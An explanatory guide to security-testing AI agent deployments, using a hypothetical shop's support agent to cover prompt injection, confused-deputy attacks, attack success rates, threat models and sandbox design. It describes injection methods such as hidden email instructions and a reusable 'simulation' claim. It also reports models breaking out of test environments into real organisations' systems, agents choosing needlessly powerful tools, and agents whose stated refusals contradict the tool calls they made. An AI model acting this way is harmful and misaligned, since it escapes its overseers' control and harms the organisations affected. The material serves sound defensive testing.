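# Security testing of AI agent deployments: tools, credentials, APIs and signed configurations

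## What surrounds the model in an agent deployment, and why it decides the damage

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software, in repeated steps, towards a goal. A language model on its own only produces text. It can issue a refund, delete a file or send an email because someone has connected it to tools, the services behind them, the credentials for those services, and the files that define what the agent may do. Security testing of an agent deployment means attacking those connections in a safe copy before release, to learn how much harm the agent could do if it made a mistake or someone manipulated it.

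Security testing of AI agents grew out of penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems and explain how they did it. Much of the method still applies unchanged. The model makes testing harder because it is instructed in ordinary language, through text that strangers can write, and it may respond differently to the same text on two runs.

### One cycle of an agent

A hypothetical online shop has 200,000 customers and a support agent that reads tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email. A customer writes to complain that a kettle arrived cracked.

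The cycle starts in the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which they run. The harness combines the standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, and the customer's ticket into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns a short structured request, in effect "look up order 48213". Nothing happens outside the model until the harness parses this request and runs the tool, a function that the shop's engineers wrote or an outside supplier provided. Many deployments offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for discovering and calling them. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server.

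The tool then calls the order system's API, the interface through which other programs request data or actions. It sends a credential with the call, in this case an API key, which is a secret string that proves the caller's identity. The API checks the key and its scope, meaning the actions and resources the key permits, and returns the order record. The harness adds that record to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request for the refund tool. In the next round it outputs a request for the email tool, and then it stops. The configuration, a set of files and settings, determines in advance which instructions, tools and permissions this process uses.

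The model only proposes actions. Every effect on the world passes through the harness, a tool, a credential and an API, each of which is ordinary software that can block an action if it is built to do so. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that a harness does not inherently isolate anything. Isolation comes from the execution environment, such as a sandbox that limits which files, processes and networks running code can touch, and from the controls around it, such as egress rules that limit which outside addresses the system may contact.

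The shop's engineers worked in a hurry and left four faults:

- The refund tool has no upper limit.
- The order API returns any of the 200,000 customers' records to any caller who holds the key, no matter whose ticket is open.
- The key stays valid for a year, and twelve agents share it.
- The configuration file sits in a shared folder without a digital signature, so anyone with write access to the folder can change the agent's instructions or tools, and nothing will detect the change.

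None of these is a fault in the model. Swapping in another model, better or worse, would leave all four in place.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. The harness can label the parts, but no label forces the model to treat the customer's words only as data. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting text in something the agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the think tank FDD (2026) concluded that without a clear line between instructions and data, it may be impossible to fully remove an injection once it has entered a system.

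Anthropic describes a simple attack in the system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, the report on the model's testing published with its release in September 2026. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that asks for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a particular victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. In the shop, the ticket is the obvious place to hide such text, but a gift message attached to an order would work as well. It would reach the model through the order API, which engineers tend to trust.

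Security engineers have long called such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less access tricks into using its own access for them. A customer who can't issue a refund or open a stranger's order can do both by steering an agent that can. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May 2026, gives an example. An update agent has broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the security patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The logs of such an abuse also look legitimate, because a trusted identity performed every step.

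An agent's access can exceed its authority even without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and amount may fall within the rules, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

### Reach and blast radius

An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or contact. Its blast radius is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have been applied. OpenAI uses nearly the same two terms and adds a third, the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another party has to make an independent decision.

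In the shop, reach and blast radius are almost the same because no controls limit the agent's ability to read every customer's record, refund any sum and email any address. Now suppose that the refund service rejects anything above $100 unless a person approves it, and that the order API returns only the orders of the customer whose ticket is open. The model is just as easy to manipulate, but the worst it can do on one ticket is now to issue a wrong refund of $100 and send a copy of one customer's orders to the wrong person. An attacker could still open a thousand tickets, so a per-ticket limit also needs a daily limit across all tickets.

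Human approval covers less than it seems to. A person who must approve each outgoing email can stop it from being sent. But OpenAI points out that the agent has already read the data by then, and that the data may leave by another route that needs no approval.

### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

The case for enforcing limits in the surrounding software runs like this:

1. Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can get the model to follow that text some fraction of the time.
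2. That person can try again, usually at little cost.
3. Over the life of a deployment, at least one attempt will therefore probably succeed.
4. A success means that the model's own judgement has failed. A limit that depends on that judgement, such as a line in the prompt forbidding refunds above $100, can fail at the same moment.
5. The limits that still hold are the ones that other software enforces.

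The best public evidence that models can be manipulated comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models through the emails, web pages and code that an agent would read during a task. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

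Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call tools, like the shop's, and 2.5% of the time against coding agents. One family of nearly identical attacks, using the claim that the model was in a simulation, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. General ability gave little protection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation, not statistically significant, between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack.

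The attackers could see the whole conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, unlike a stranger writing to the shop. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The argument also holds at lower rates, because repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a script can file 300 support tickets in minutes. If the model is ten times as resistant, at 0.1% per attempt, the attacker has about a 26% chance with 300 tickets and needs roughly 3,000 to reach 95%.

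Treating attempts as independent can overstate or understate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred 63%. The formula would have given 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, presumably because some targets resist a given attacker however often that attacker tries. But attackers also learn from earlier attempts. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of weak points. A few models' curves steepened partway through, perhaps because participants had found a trick they could reuse. Retries also leave traces, and Anthropic notes that they raise the chance of detection, which helps companies that monitor for them.

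### Whether better models will remove the problem

Those 13 models are old now, and the best newer ones are much harder to fool. Gray Swan built a follow-up benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. Anthropic reports that 0.1% of them succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 at the first attempt and 1.0% within fifteen attempts. The best model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% within fifteen, and most were between 24% and 53%. These figures are already dated, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a successor on 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the direct injections that the company's automated attacker generates, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported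 no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. It is reasonable to ask whether the first step of the argument will hold for much longer.

The lower attack success rate is a real improvement. A shop whose most likely attacker copies a known trick from a forum may avoid most of the incidents it would otherwise have had. The lower rate also gives the shop more time to respond, because an attacker who needs thousands of tickets is easier to notice than one who needs twenty.

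But attackers improve as well. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition, and it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. GPT-Red then attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to fifty cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The system's minimum price of fifty cents, not anything in the model, determined the loss on each item.

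The Fable 5.1 system card describes a test in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The attacker broke 38 of the scenarios, and 57% of its attempts succeeded. Filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them cut the success rate to 13%, but 36 scenarios could still be broken. Anthropic considers this attacker far better placed than a real one because it trained on the same scenarios it later attacked. Every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests when a classifier in Anthropic's service suspects misuse for hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have missed the deployment's vulnerability, which came from the routing rule.

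Other parts of the deployment also affect how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding setting. In a graphical setting, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported rates of 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for attacks that arrive through tools and content, which is how they would reach the shop's agent. The browser results also depend partly on software around the model. In a later test on 110 browser environments, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven with its safeguards off and in none with them on.

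Many companies will run a model other than the most resistant one because of price or control. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares eleven current open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, under one fixed attack. The attack's success rate ranged from zero to 45%. A short policy in the prompt, telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data, cut the worst model's rate on one of the two test sets from 43.4% to 1.1%. Such instructions are well worth having, but they only make a successful attack less likely, without guaranteeing an upper limit on its probability. Reflection AI also cautions that the test did not cover attackers who adapt to the policy. A persistent automated search could still find a successful attack on the company's own model, Beam, in most scenarios.

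Even if the model were perfectly immune to injection, three of the shop's faults would be almost as dangerous as before. A thief with the year-long key could call the order API directly and collect customer records without running the model. A disgruntled employee could rewrite the unsigned configuration, and the model would follow its new instructions. A misplaced decimal point could still lead to a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle.

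### Five categories of risk

The six agencies sort the risks into five categories and give a scenario for each. The table summarizes these from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance.

| Category | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent holds more access than its task needs | An attacker compromises a minor tool of a procurement agent, inherits the agent's broad access, alters contracts and approves payments |
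| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, permission checks only at start-up, weak separation between agents | An attacker takes over a scheduling component of a support-ticket agent, exploits cached permissions and moves on to the billing and refund agents |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in unintended ways, or obeys a malicious request | The update agent deletes the firewall logs |
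| Structural | Errors and attacks spread through the links between agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth until resources run short; one then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions to the rest |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct what caused an action | Several agents jointly produce a wrong payment, and fragmented logs hide which of them erred |

The support-ticket scenario closely resembles the invented shop, but some of the shop's faults belong in more than one row. The shared key is a privilege risk because whoever steals it can pose as any of the twelve agents. It is also an accountability risk because the order system's log will show the same key whichever agent acted. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Even after the engineers fix all four faults, an agent that moves money and reads customer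 records is hard to reconcile with that advice.

### Old weaknesses or new ones

There is some disagreement about whether agents pose a new kind of security problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners hold that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to secure them within their existing frameworks, using familiar rules such as least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task needs. Others emphasise the risks that are new. NIST invited comments in January through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the industry group BSA named four threats it considers unique to agents, including autonomous behaviour that results in real-world actions.

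NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters both that agents present novel security threats and that the fundamental principles of cyber security remain relevant but need adapting.

The same mixture appears in a list that many testers start from, which OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking common software weaknesses, released for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes its ten entries. Six closely resemble problems in conventional software: tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. The other four stem more from the model. Goal hijack is prompt injection that redirects the agent's task.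 Memory and context poisoning is planted text that keeps affecting the agent's behaviour long after the agent first read it. Human-agent trust exploitation covers polished explanations that lead a person to approve something harmful, and rogue agents are those that conceal what they do or act on aims of their own.

By that measure, none of the shop's four faults is new. An auditor of conventional software would also object to an uncapped refund function, a shared year-long key, an API that gives any caller any record, and an unsigned configuration file. The agent changes who can trigger these faults. In a conventional system, the refund function runs only where a developer wrote code to call it, but in the shop, anyone who can file a ticket may be able to trigger it.

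Developers can prevent SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by sending commands and data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate instructions from data in language models. Testers can still check the key, the API and the configuration file much as they would for any other software, and one clear failure proves the fault. But an attack that has to pass through the model may fail forty times and succeed on the forty-first, so a single refusal is little evidence that the model will resist the attack.

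## Deciding what to test and building a safe place to test it

Before attacking the agent, a tester lists its connections, decides which attackers to assume, traces how each could cause harm, names the control that should stop them, and writes a test for that control. The tester then builds a safe place to run the tests. A tester who skips this preparation and starts by typing attacks into a support ticket will learn something about the model but may never test the year-long key or the configuration file.

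### The inventory

For each agent, OpenAI recommends recording an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The record should also state each tool's expected effect, because approving a familiar service does not mean approving everything it can do. The tester adds every credential, API and configuration file, and then every place where outside text can enter. OWASP's *AI security testing* lists user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents as entry points.

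The shop has a short inventory of three tools, the APIs behind them, one key and one configuration file. Listing the key already reveals a problem, because eleven other agents share it and any of them could leak it. The text entry points take longer to find. Customers write the ticket and the gift message, but they also type their own names and delivery addresses, which the order API returns to the model too.

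It helps to compare the permissions an agent needs with those it has, because each surplus permission is a place to start looking for an attack. SRLabs' *AI Security*, a testing firm's account of its method, makes this comparison for an imaginary ticket assistant. The assistant needs only to read the open ticket and search the public help articles, but it can also read every ticket and the internal wiki, call the user-administration API, and use a directory token that works outside the application.

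The inventory should also include the machine the agent runs on. SRLabs points out that a sandbox without internet access may still reach an internal package registry that is connected to the internet.

### Attackers and what each can touch

A control that stops one attacker may be irrelevant to another. Four positions cover most of the shop's risk:

- An outsider has no account and can only supply text, by writing a ticket or attaching a file.
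- An ordinary user, here a customer with an account, can also place orders, fill in the gift message and watch how the agent responds.
- An insider with edit rights can change the configuration file and may be able to read the key.
- A compromised tool supplier controls what a tool does and what text it returns, and has whatever access the shop gave the tool.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, uses five classes, two of which refine this list. A malicious content provider plants text that an agent later reads, for example in a web page, and may never use the agent. A compromised service is an email account, customer database or other service that the agent already relies on and that an attacker has taken over. The insider class also covers honest mistakes, which seems right for a shop whose four faults all came from haste.

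During a test, the tester should have the same access as the attacker being simulated. If a tester logged in as an administrator can open a stranger's order, that doesn't show whether a customer could.

### From a path to a test

An attack path runs from something an attacker can write or hold to a harmful effect. In the shop, one path starts when an instruction in a gift message reaches the model through the order API. The model then requests another customer's record and tries to send an email to an outside address. Dehghantanha draws such paths as graphs, labels each link with the technique and the precondition it requires, and marks the links that a control could break. For example, if the order API blocks the request for the other customer's record, the gift message can't expose that record through this path, however it is worded.

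SRLabs holds that prompt injection needs three things to cause damage: private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. This describes data theft well, but a fraudulent refund needs only untrusted content and a refund tool. Tools that look harmless separately can also enable an attack together, such as one that reads customer records and one that sends email, so OpenAI wants testers to test combinations as separate cases.

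Some attack paths don't involve the model. SRLabs describes a publicly reachable company assistant with a debugging mode left on, which led to administrator credentials and then to the identity tokens the assistant held. The firm stresses that this is one case and doesn't show how common the problem is. It still tests exposed settings first, then identity and the surrounding application, and the model last.

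For each path, the tester names the independent control that should stop it. An instruction in the prompt is not an independent control, because it can fail together with the model. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A refund cap therefore belongs in the refund service, where it also applies to any program that bypasses the harness.

A usable test specifies the attacker's position, the action, the expected result and where the evidence will appear. "Try to trick the agent into a large refund", for example, has no expected result. OWASP recommends first checking that the control works in normal use. A $40 refund should go through, because a service that refuses everything would also pass the attack test. Next, the tester sends crafted requests directly to the tool layer, bypassing the model. If the tester attacks only through tickets and the model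 declines, the refund service never receives a request and the refund cap remains untested.

The table applies this to the shop, using a refund limit of $100.

| Path | Control that should stop it | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket → model → refund tool → money leaves | Cap in the refund service | Request $101 without approval, first directly and then through a ticket | The service refuses and the ledger does not change |
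| Gift message → model → another customer's record | Order API checks whose ticket is open | With customer A's ticket open, request customer B's order | The API returns nothing from B's record |
| Gift message → model → email to a stranger | Email service accepts only the address on the ticket | Request an email to a different address | The service refuses and the test mailbox stays empty |
| Stolen key → order API, without the model | A separate, short-lived key for each agent | Use a copied key after its expiry, then another after revocation | The API rejects both and logs which agent's key it was |
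| Edited configuration → new instructions | Harness checks a signature before loading the file | Change one harmless line and restart the agent | The harness refuses to load the file and raises an alert |
| Supplier's update → tool gains a new action | Harness accepts only reviewed tool versions | Offer an altered tool from a test MCP server | The new action stays unavailable until someone approves it |

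The shop currently has no controls on the first five paths, so those tests will fail. They are still worth running once, because a demonstrated failure is harder to dispute than an empty cell in a spreadsheet.

### Eight failure classes as a check for gaps

A list of paths can omit those its writer didn't think of. OpenAI's guide lists eight classes of attack or failure to test, which it describes as illustrative, and what to validate for each. The last column applies them to the shop.

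| Failure class | What OpenAI says to validate | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions | No ticket can approve its own $500 refund |
| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Tool use and chains of actions stay within the task | An order lookup followed by an email does not carry a record to a stranger |
| Identity and delegation abuse | Authentication, scope, delegation, replay protection and revocation all work | A revoked key stops working everywhere |
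| Supply-chain compromise | New capabilities and updates get a proper review | An update to the email tool waits for approval |
| Context and memory poisoning | Stored context is isolated and reviewed, and cannot silently redirect sensitive actions | A note saved from one ticket does not affect the next customer's refund |
| Sensitive-data disclosure | Limits on data access and external actions hold | The agent cannot email out a list of customers |
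| Runaway or cascading execution | Execution and delegation have enforceable limits | A thousand tickets run into a daily refund cap |
| Control and audit tampering | Controls stay effective and actions are attributable | The agent cannot edit its log, and each entry identifies one agent |

Compared with the second table, the first lacks three attack paths: one through stored memory, one that uses a flood of individually permitted refunds, and one in which an agent or attacker alters the logs. The tester should add each path or record why it does not apply. OWASP asks testers to set a minimum coverage before they start and to report untested categories as findings.

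### Access to code, and who does the testing

Testing without access to the code shows what an attacker would encounter, including settings that differ from the documentation. But it is slow, and it can miss faults that the agent doesn't trigger. If the model always requests the right customer's order, a tester working only through tickets might never discover that the API would return any customer's order. An engineer reading the API's code could see the missing check in minutes. Reading code can also miss faults, because the code may be sound while the deployed key has far too wide a scope. SRLabs tests first as a plain user, then with the prompts and tool connections disclosed, and finally with the architecture and code open. Where time allows only one of these positions, the open one usually gives more for the money, and a control that works only while attackers don't know about it is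 weak anyway.

Internal testers know the system and can retest the same afternoon, but they share the assumptions of the people who built it. The best recent evidence for outside testers with deep access comes from AI developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. The pilot found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A later six-day investigation at OpenAI was more constrained. The outside evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

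Both engagements were short and took place at unusual companies, and neither compared outsiders with an internal team given the same time, but they suggest what to settle in the contract. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company explain any refusal to provide information. The evaluator should keep editorial control of the report, with the company entitled only to narrow redactions.

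### Why the test environment needs its own defences

An outside tester can also introduce a new risk. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed.

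The causes differed. OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them. Anthropic's models had open internet access because of a configuration error at Irregular, an outside testing firm, although the prompt stated that they had none. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. Raftari's *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini accessed three real organisations during an Irregular evaluation. Google says the model stopped each time, though only after it had gained access.

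Anthropic's first review was also incomplete. Raftari recounts that the company found a fourth incident, from January, only after examining sessions the review had left out. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the EU could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

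A support agent is very different from the models in these cases, which developers had asked to break into systems with the usual safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. Even then, incidents were rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But the risk grows with the number of runs. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a campaign of 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident. The configuration error could also happen anywhere. A shop that copies its production settings into a test environment and forgets to change the email server will send its test attacks to real customers.

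The tester also cannot rely on the model to notice that a target is real and stop. Of the three models in Anthropic's July report, only the newest stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both, citing the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

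### Building the test environment

OWASP recommends that the test environment use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production. Attacks should enter through the same interface that customers use, so that they pass through the same filters. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, starts each test in a fresh container, an isolated and disposable software environment. It resets the container afterwards so that a note planted in one test can't cause a failure in a later one. It keeps stored state between sessions only when they belong to the same test.

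Every customer, order and address in the copy should be invented. Invented names need checking too. Irregular chose a fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain, and some models attacked the real site. The firm now wants to repeat the check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Domains ending in .test or .example avoid the problem, since internet standards reserve those endings. The environment itself can also reveal real details. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that, from inside a sandbox, identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

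The copy should not contain production keys. Even the model's API key should stay outside the sandbox, with a separate program attaching it to requests. Anthropic notes that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox it never entered. Raftari recommends that any secrets inside be synthetic or honeytokens, which are decoy credentials that grant no access and trigger an alarm when someone tries them. The shop could put a decoy "refund administrator" key in a file that the agent can read but has no reason to use. An alarm would then show that the agent, or someone steering it, had tried to get more access. If there is no alarm, the agent may still have read the key without trying it.

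Decoys need their own test, because they can be recognised as traps or stop working unnoticed. The set-up in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment with decoys for AI attackers, rejects any visible path containing words such as "decoy" or "honeypot". When a missing module silently removed some of the decoy pages, the researchers had to validate the set-up again. The shop's tester should trigger every decoy once before the test starts and confirm that the alarm reaches a person.

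**Outside connections.** NVIDIA's AI red team, an in-house group that attacks the company's own systems to test them, lists blocking all outbound traffic except to known-good addresses as a mandatory control for agents. Anthropic's default for hacking evaluations is stricter and allows only the connection to the model. The shop's copy can follow that default if stand-ins replace the payment and email services and record each request without forwarding it. The shop can authorise attacks on its own copy, but not on a supplier's live service.

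*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes two boundaries, the sandbox and an independently enforced outer boundary that holds even if the sandbox fails. The monitoring, logs and any simulated outside systems sit between the two, where the agent cannot alter the controls or the evidence. The paper also calls for an independent check that each block works. For the shop, a tester would attempt a connection from inside the sandbox and look for the blocked attempt in a network record that the blocking software did not produce. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, a check that would probably have caught the open connection.

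Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The useful part of this stop procedure is that responders pause by default when they are uncertain.

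The shop's stop conditions might be a connection attempt to an unlisted address, the appearance of a real customer's data, or the loss of monitoring. Ending the agent's process isn't enough, because the agent may already have scheduled an email or handed work to another agent. Lu therefore recommends keeping a record of everything the agent starts, storing it where the agent can't reach it, and using it to cancel any outstanding work. OpenAI's guide treats stopping the agent and revoking its access as separate operations, because a token already issued can remain valid after the task ends. The team should rehearse both stopping the agent and revoking its access before the first attack.

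After the incidents, OpenAI (2026) listed what it would review with outside testers: scope, internet access, isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. The shop needs the same list in writing, with a named person who can halt the test at any hour. Fast containment also depends on detection. The UK institute contained an incident in its own testing within about an hour of detecting it, but the evaluation had already been running for three days.

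If an AI agent carries out the attacks, it also needs to be told the limits. Anthropic advises phrasing them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. These instructions belong only in the attacking agent's prompt, because adding them to the support agent's prompt would change the system under test. Anthropic also advises confirming that each task is solvable, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. In the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

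### What a different copy distorts

Small differences between the test copy and production can produce very different results. After its incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the production harness and system prompt. A test of the bare model would have greatly overstated the risk in the product. A test can also understate the risk. If a careful engineer gives the test copy a narrower key than the production key, the test will pass and production will remain exposed.

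Making a test environment safe also makes it somewhat less realistic. Irregular argues that hacking scenarios lose fidelity without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Testers using the shop's stand-in email service cannot tell whether the real supplier would have blocked a suspicious message. Lu warns that a capable agent may notice the monitoring and behave differently, so the monitor's findings should never reach the agent.

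The tester can run important attacks both with every filter on and with the filters off. Results with the filters on describe the deployment that customers will use. With the filters off, more attacks reach the refund cap and the order API, so the tester can see whether these stop attacks when the filters fail. The tester should record the configuration with each result, list its known differences from production, and note whether each difference makes the result look better or worse.

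A few facts can only come from production. The copy has a new key, so testing it can't reveal the scope or expiry date of the key that twelve live agents share. The copy also can't show who can edit the live configuration folder. The tester should read these facts directly from the production settings, with read-only access and without launching any attack.

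## Testing what the agent's tools can do

An agent can have too much tool access in three ways. It may have tools that its task doesn't require. A tool it does need may accept any value the model supplies as an argument. Tools that are harmless individually may cause harm when used together.

Each problem has its own test, but in all three the tester should record what the tool did, because a model can write "I can't do that" after the harness has already run the call. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) notes that PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source program for automating attacks, can score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall but can't observe whether the agent called the firewall. The Alliance recommends logging the tool calls and comparing them with the agent's answers. For the shop, the stand-in payment service's ledger and the test mailbox show what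 the tools did.

### Tools the task does not need

To find surplus tools, the tester removes one tool at a time and runs a set of ordinary tickets. If the agent still completes all of them, the tool should stay out. The tester then requests the removed function directly. The harness should report that no such tool exists, and the service behind it should reject the agent's credential. The service needs its own check because someone who steals the credential can call it without going through the harness.

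The shop's agent uses all three of its tools, but one connection can bring in several functions. Suppose the email supplier's MCP server can send a single message, mail the whole customer list and change forwarding rules. If the engineers connect the server without choosing among these functions, the agent gets all three. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, Unit 42, gives the example of an agent that prepares for meetings and needs to read email but not write it. Unit 42 calls filters against injection a soft defence and the removal of tools and permissions a hard one, because only removal works every time.

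Some models often use a more powerful tool than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, each offering three narrow tools and three with broader powers. Any of the six tools could complete the task. Six of the models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%.

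Models chose overly powerful tools more often after narrow tools failed. The simulation sometimes made a narrow tool return a connection error unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of excess privilege, found more ordinary triggers. For example, models preferred tools with fewer required arguments, and they chose a broad tool when a request named several targets, even though they could have used a narrow one several times.

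Newer models may well do better, but the result suggests a simple test for any agent that has both a narrow and a broad tool. The tester makes the narrow tool time out twice and checks what the agent calls next.

### Tools that accept any argument

The shop's refund tool passes the removal test, since the agent can't do its job without it. Its fault is that it accepts any amount. For each argument, the tester writes down the permitted range, sends one value inside it and then sends values just outside it, directly to the tool layer. For refunds, the refused requests should include:

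- $101 without approval, and a negative amount.
- $60 for a $40 kettle.
- A second refund for an order that the shop has already refunded.
- A refund to a card other than the one that paid.
- Three refunds of $90 against one $270 order, which together exceed the limit that each one respects.

The refund service itself must refuse any request that exceeds a limit, and the refusal should identify that limit. OpenAI warns that users turn to less controlled systems when blocks are unclear.

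To see how much each limit helps, suppose the refund account holds $250,000 and genuine refunds total about $1,800 a day. An attacker files 1,000 tickets in one day, and every attempt to manipulate the model works.

| Limits in the refund service | Largest single refund | Largest loss in one day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $100 per refund | $100 | $100,000 |
| $100 per refund and $3,000 a day in total | $100 | $3,000 |
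| The same, but a person can approve larger refunds, up to $1,000 each and $5,000 a day | $1,000 | $8,000 |

With the limit per refund, losing everything takes 2,500 tickets instead of one. The daily limit is more effective, because after thirty $100 refunds in a day, further tickets can't increase that day's loss.

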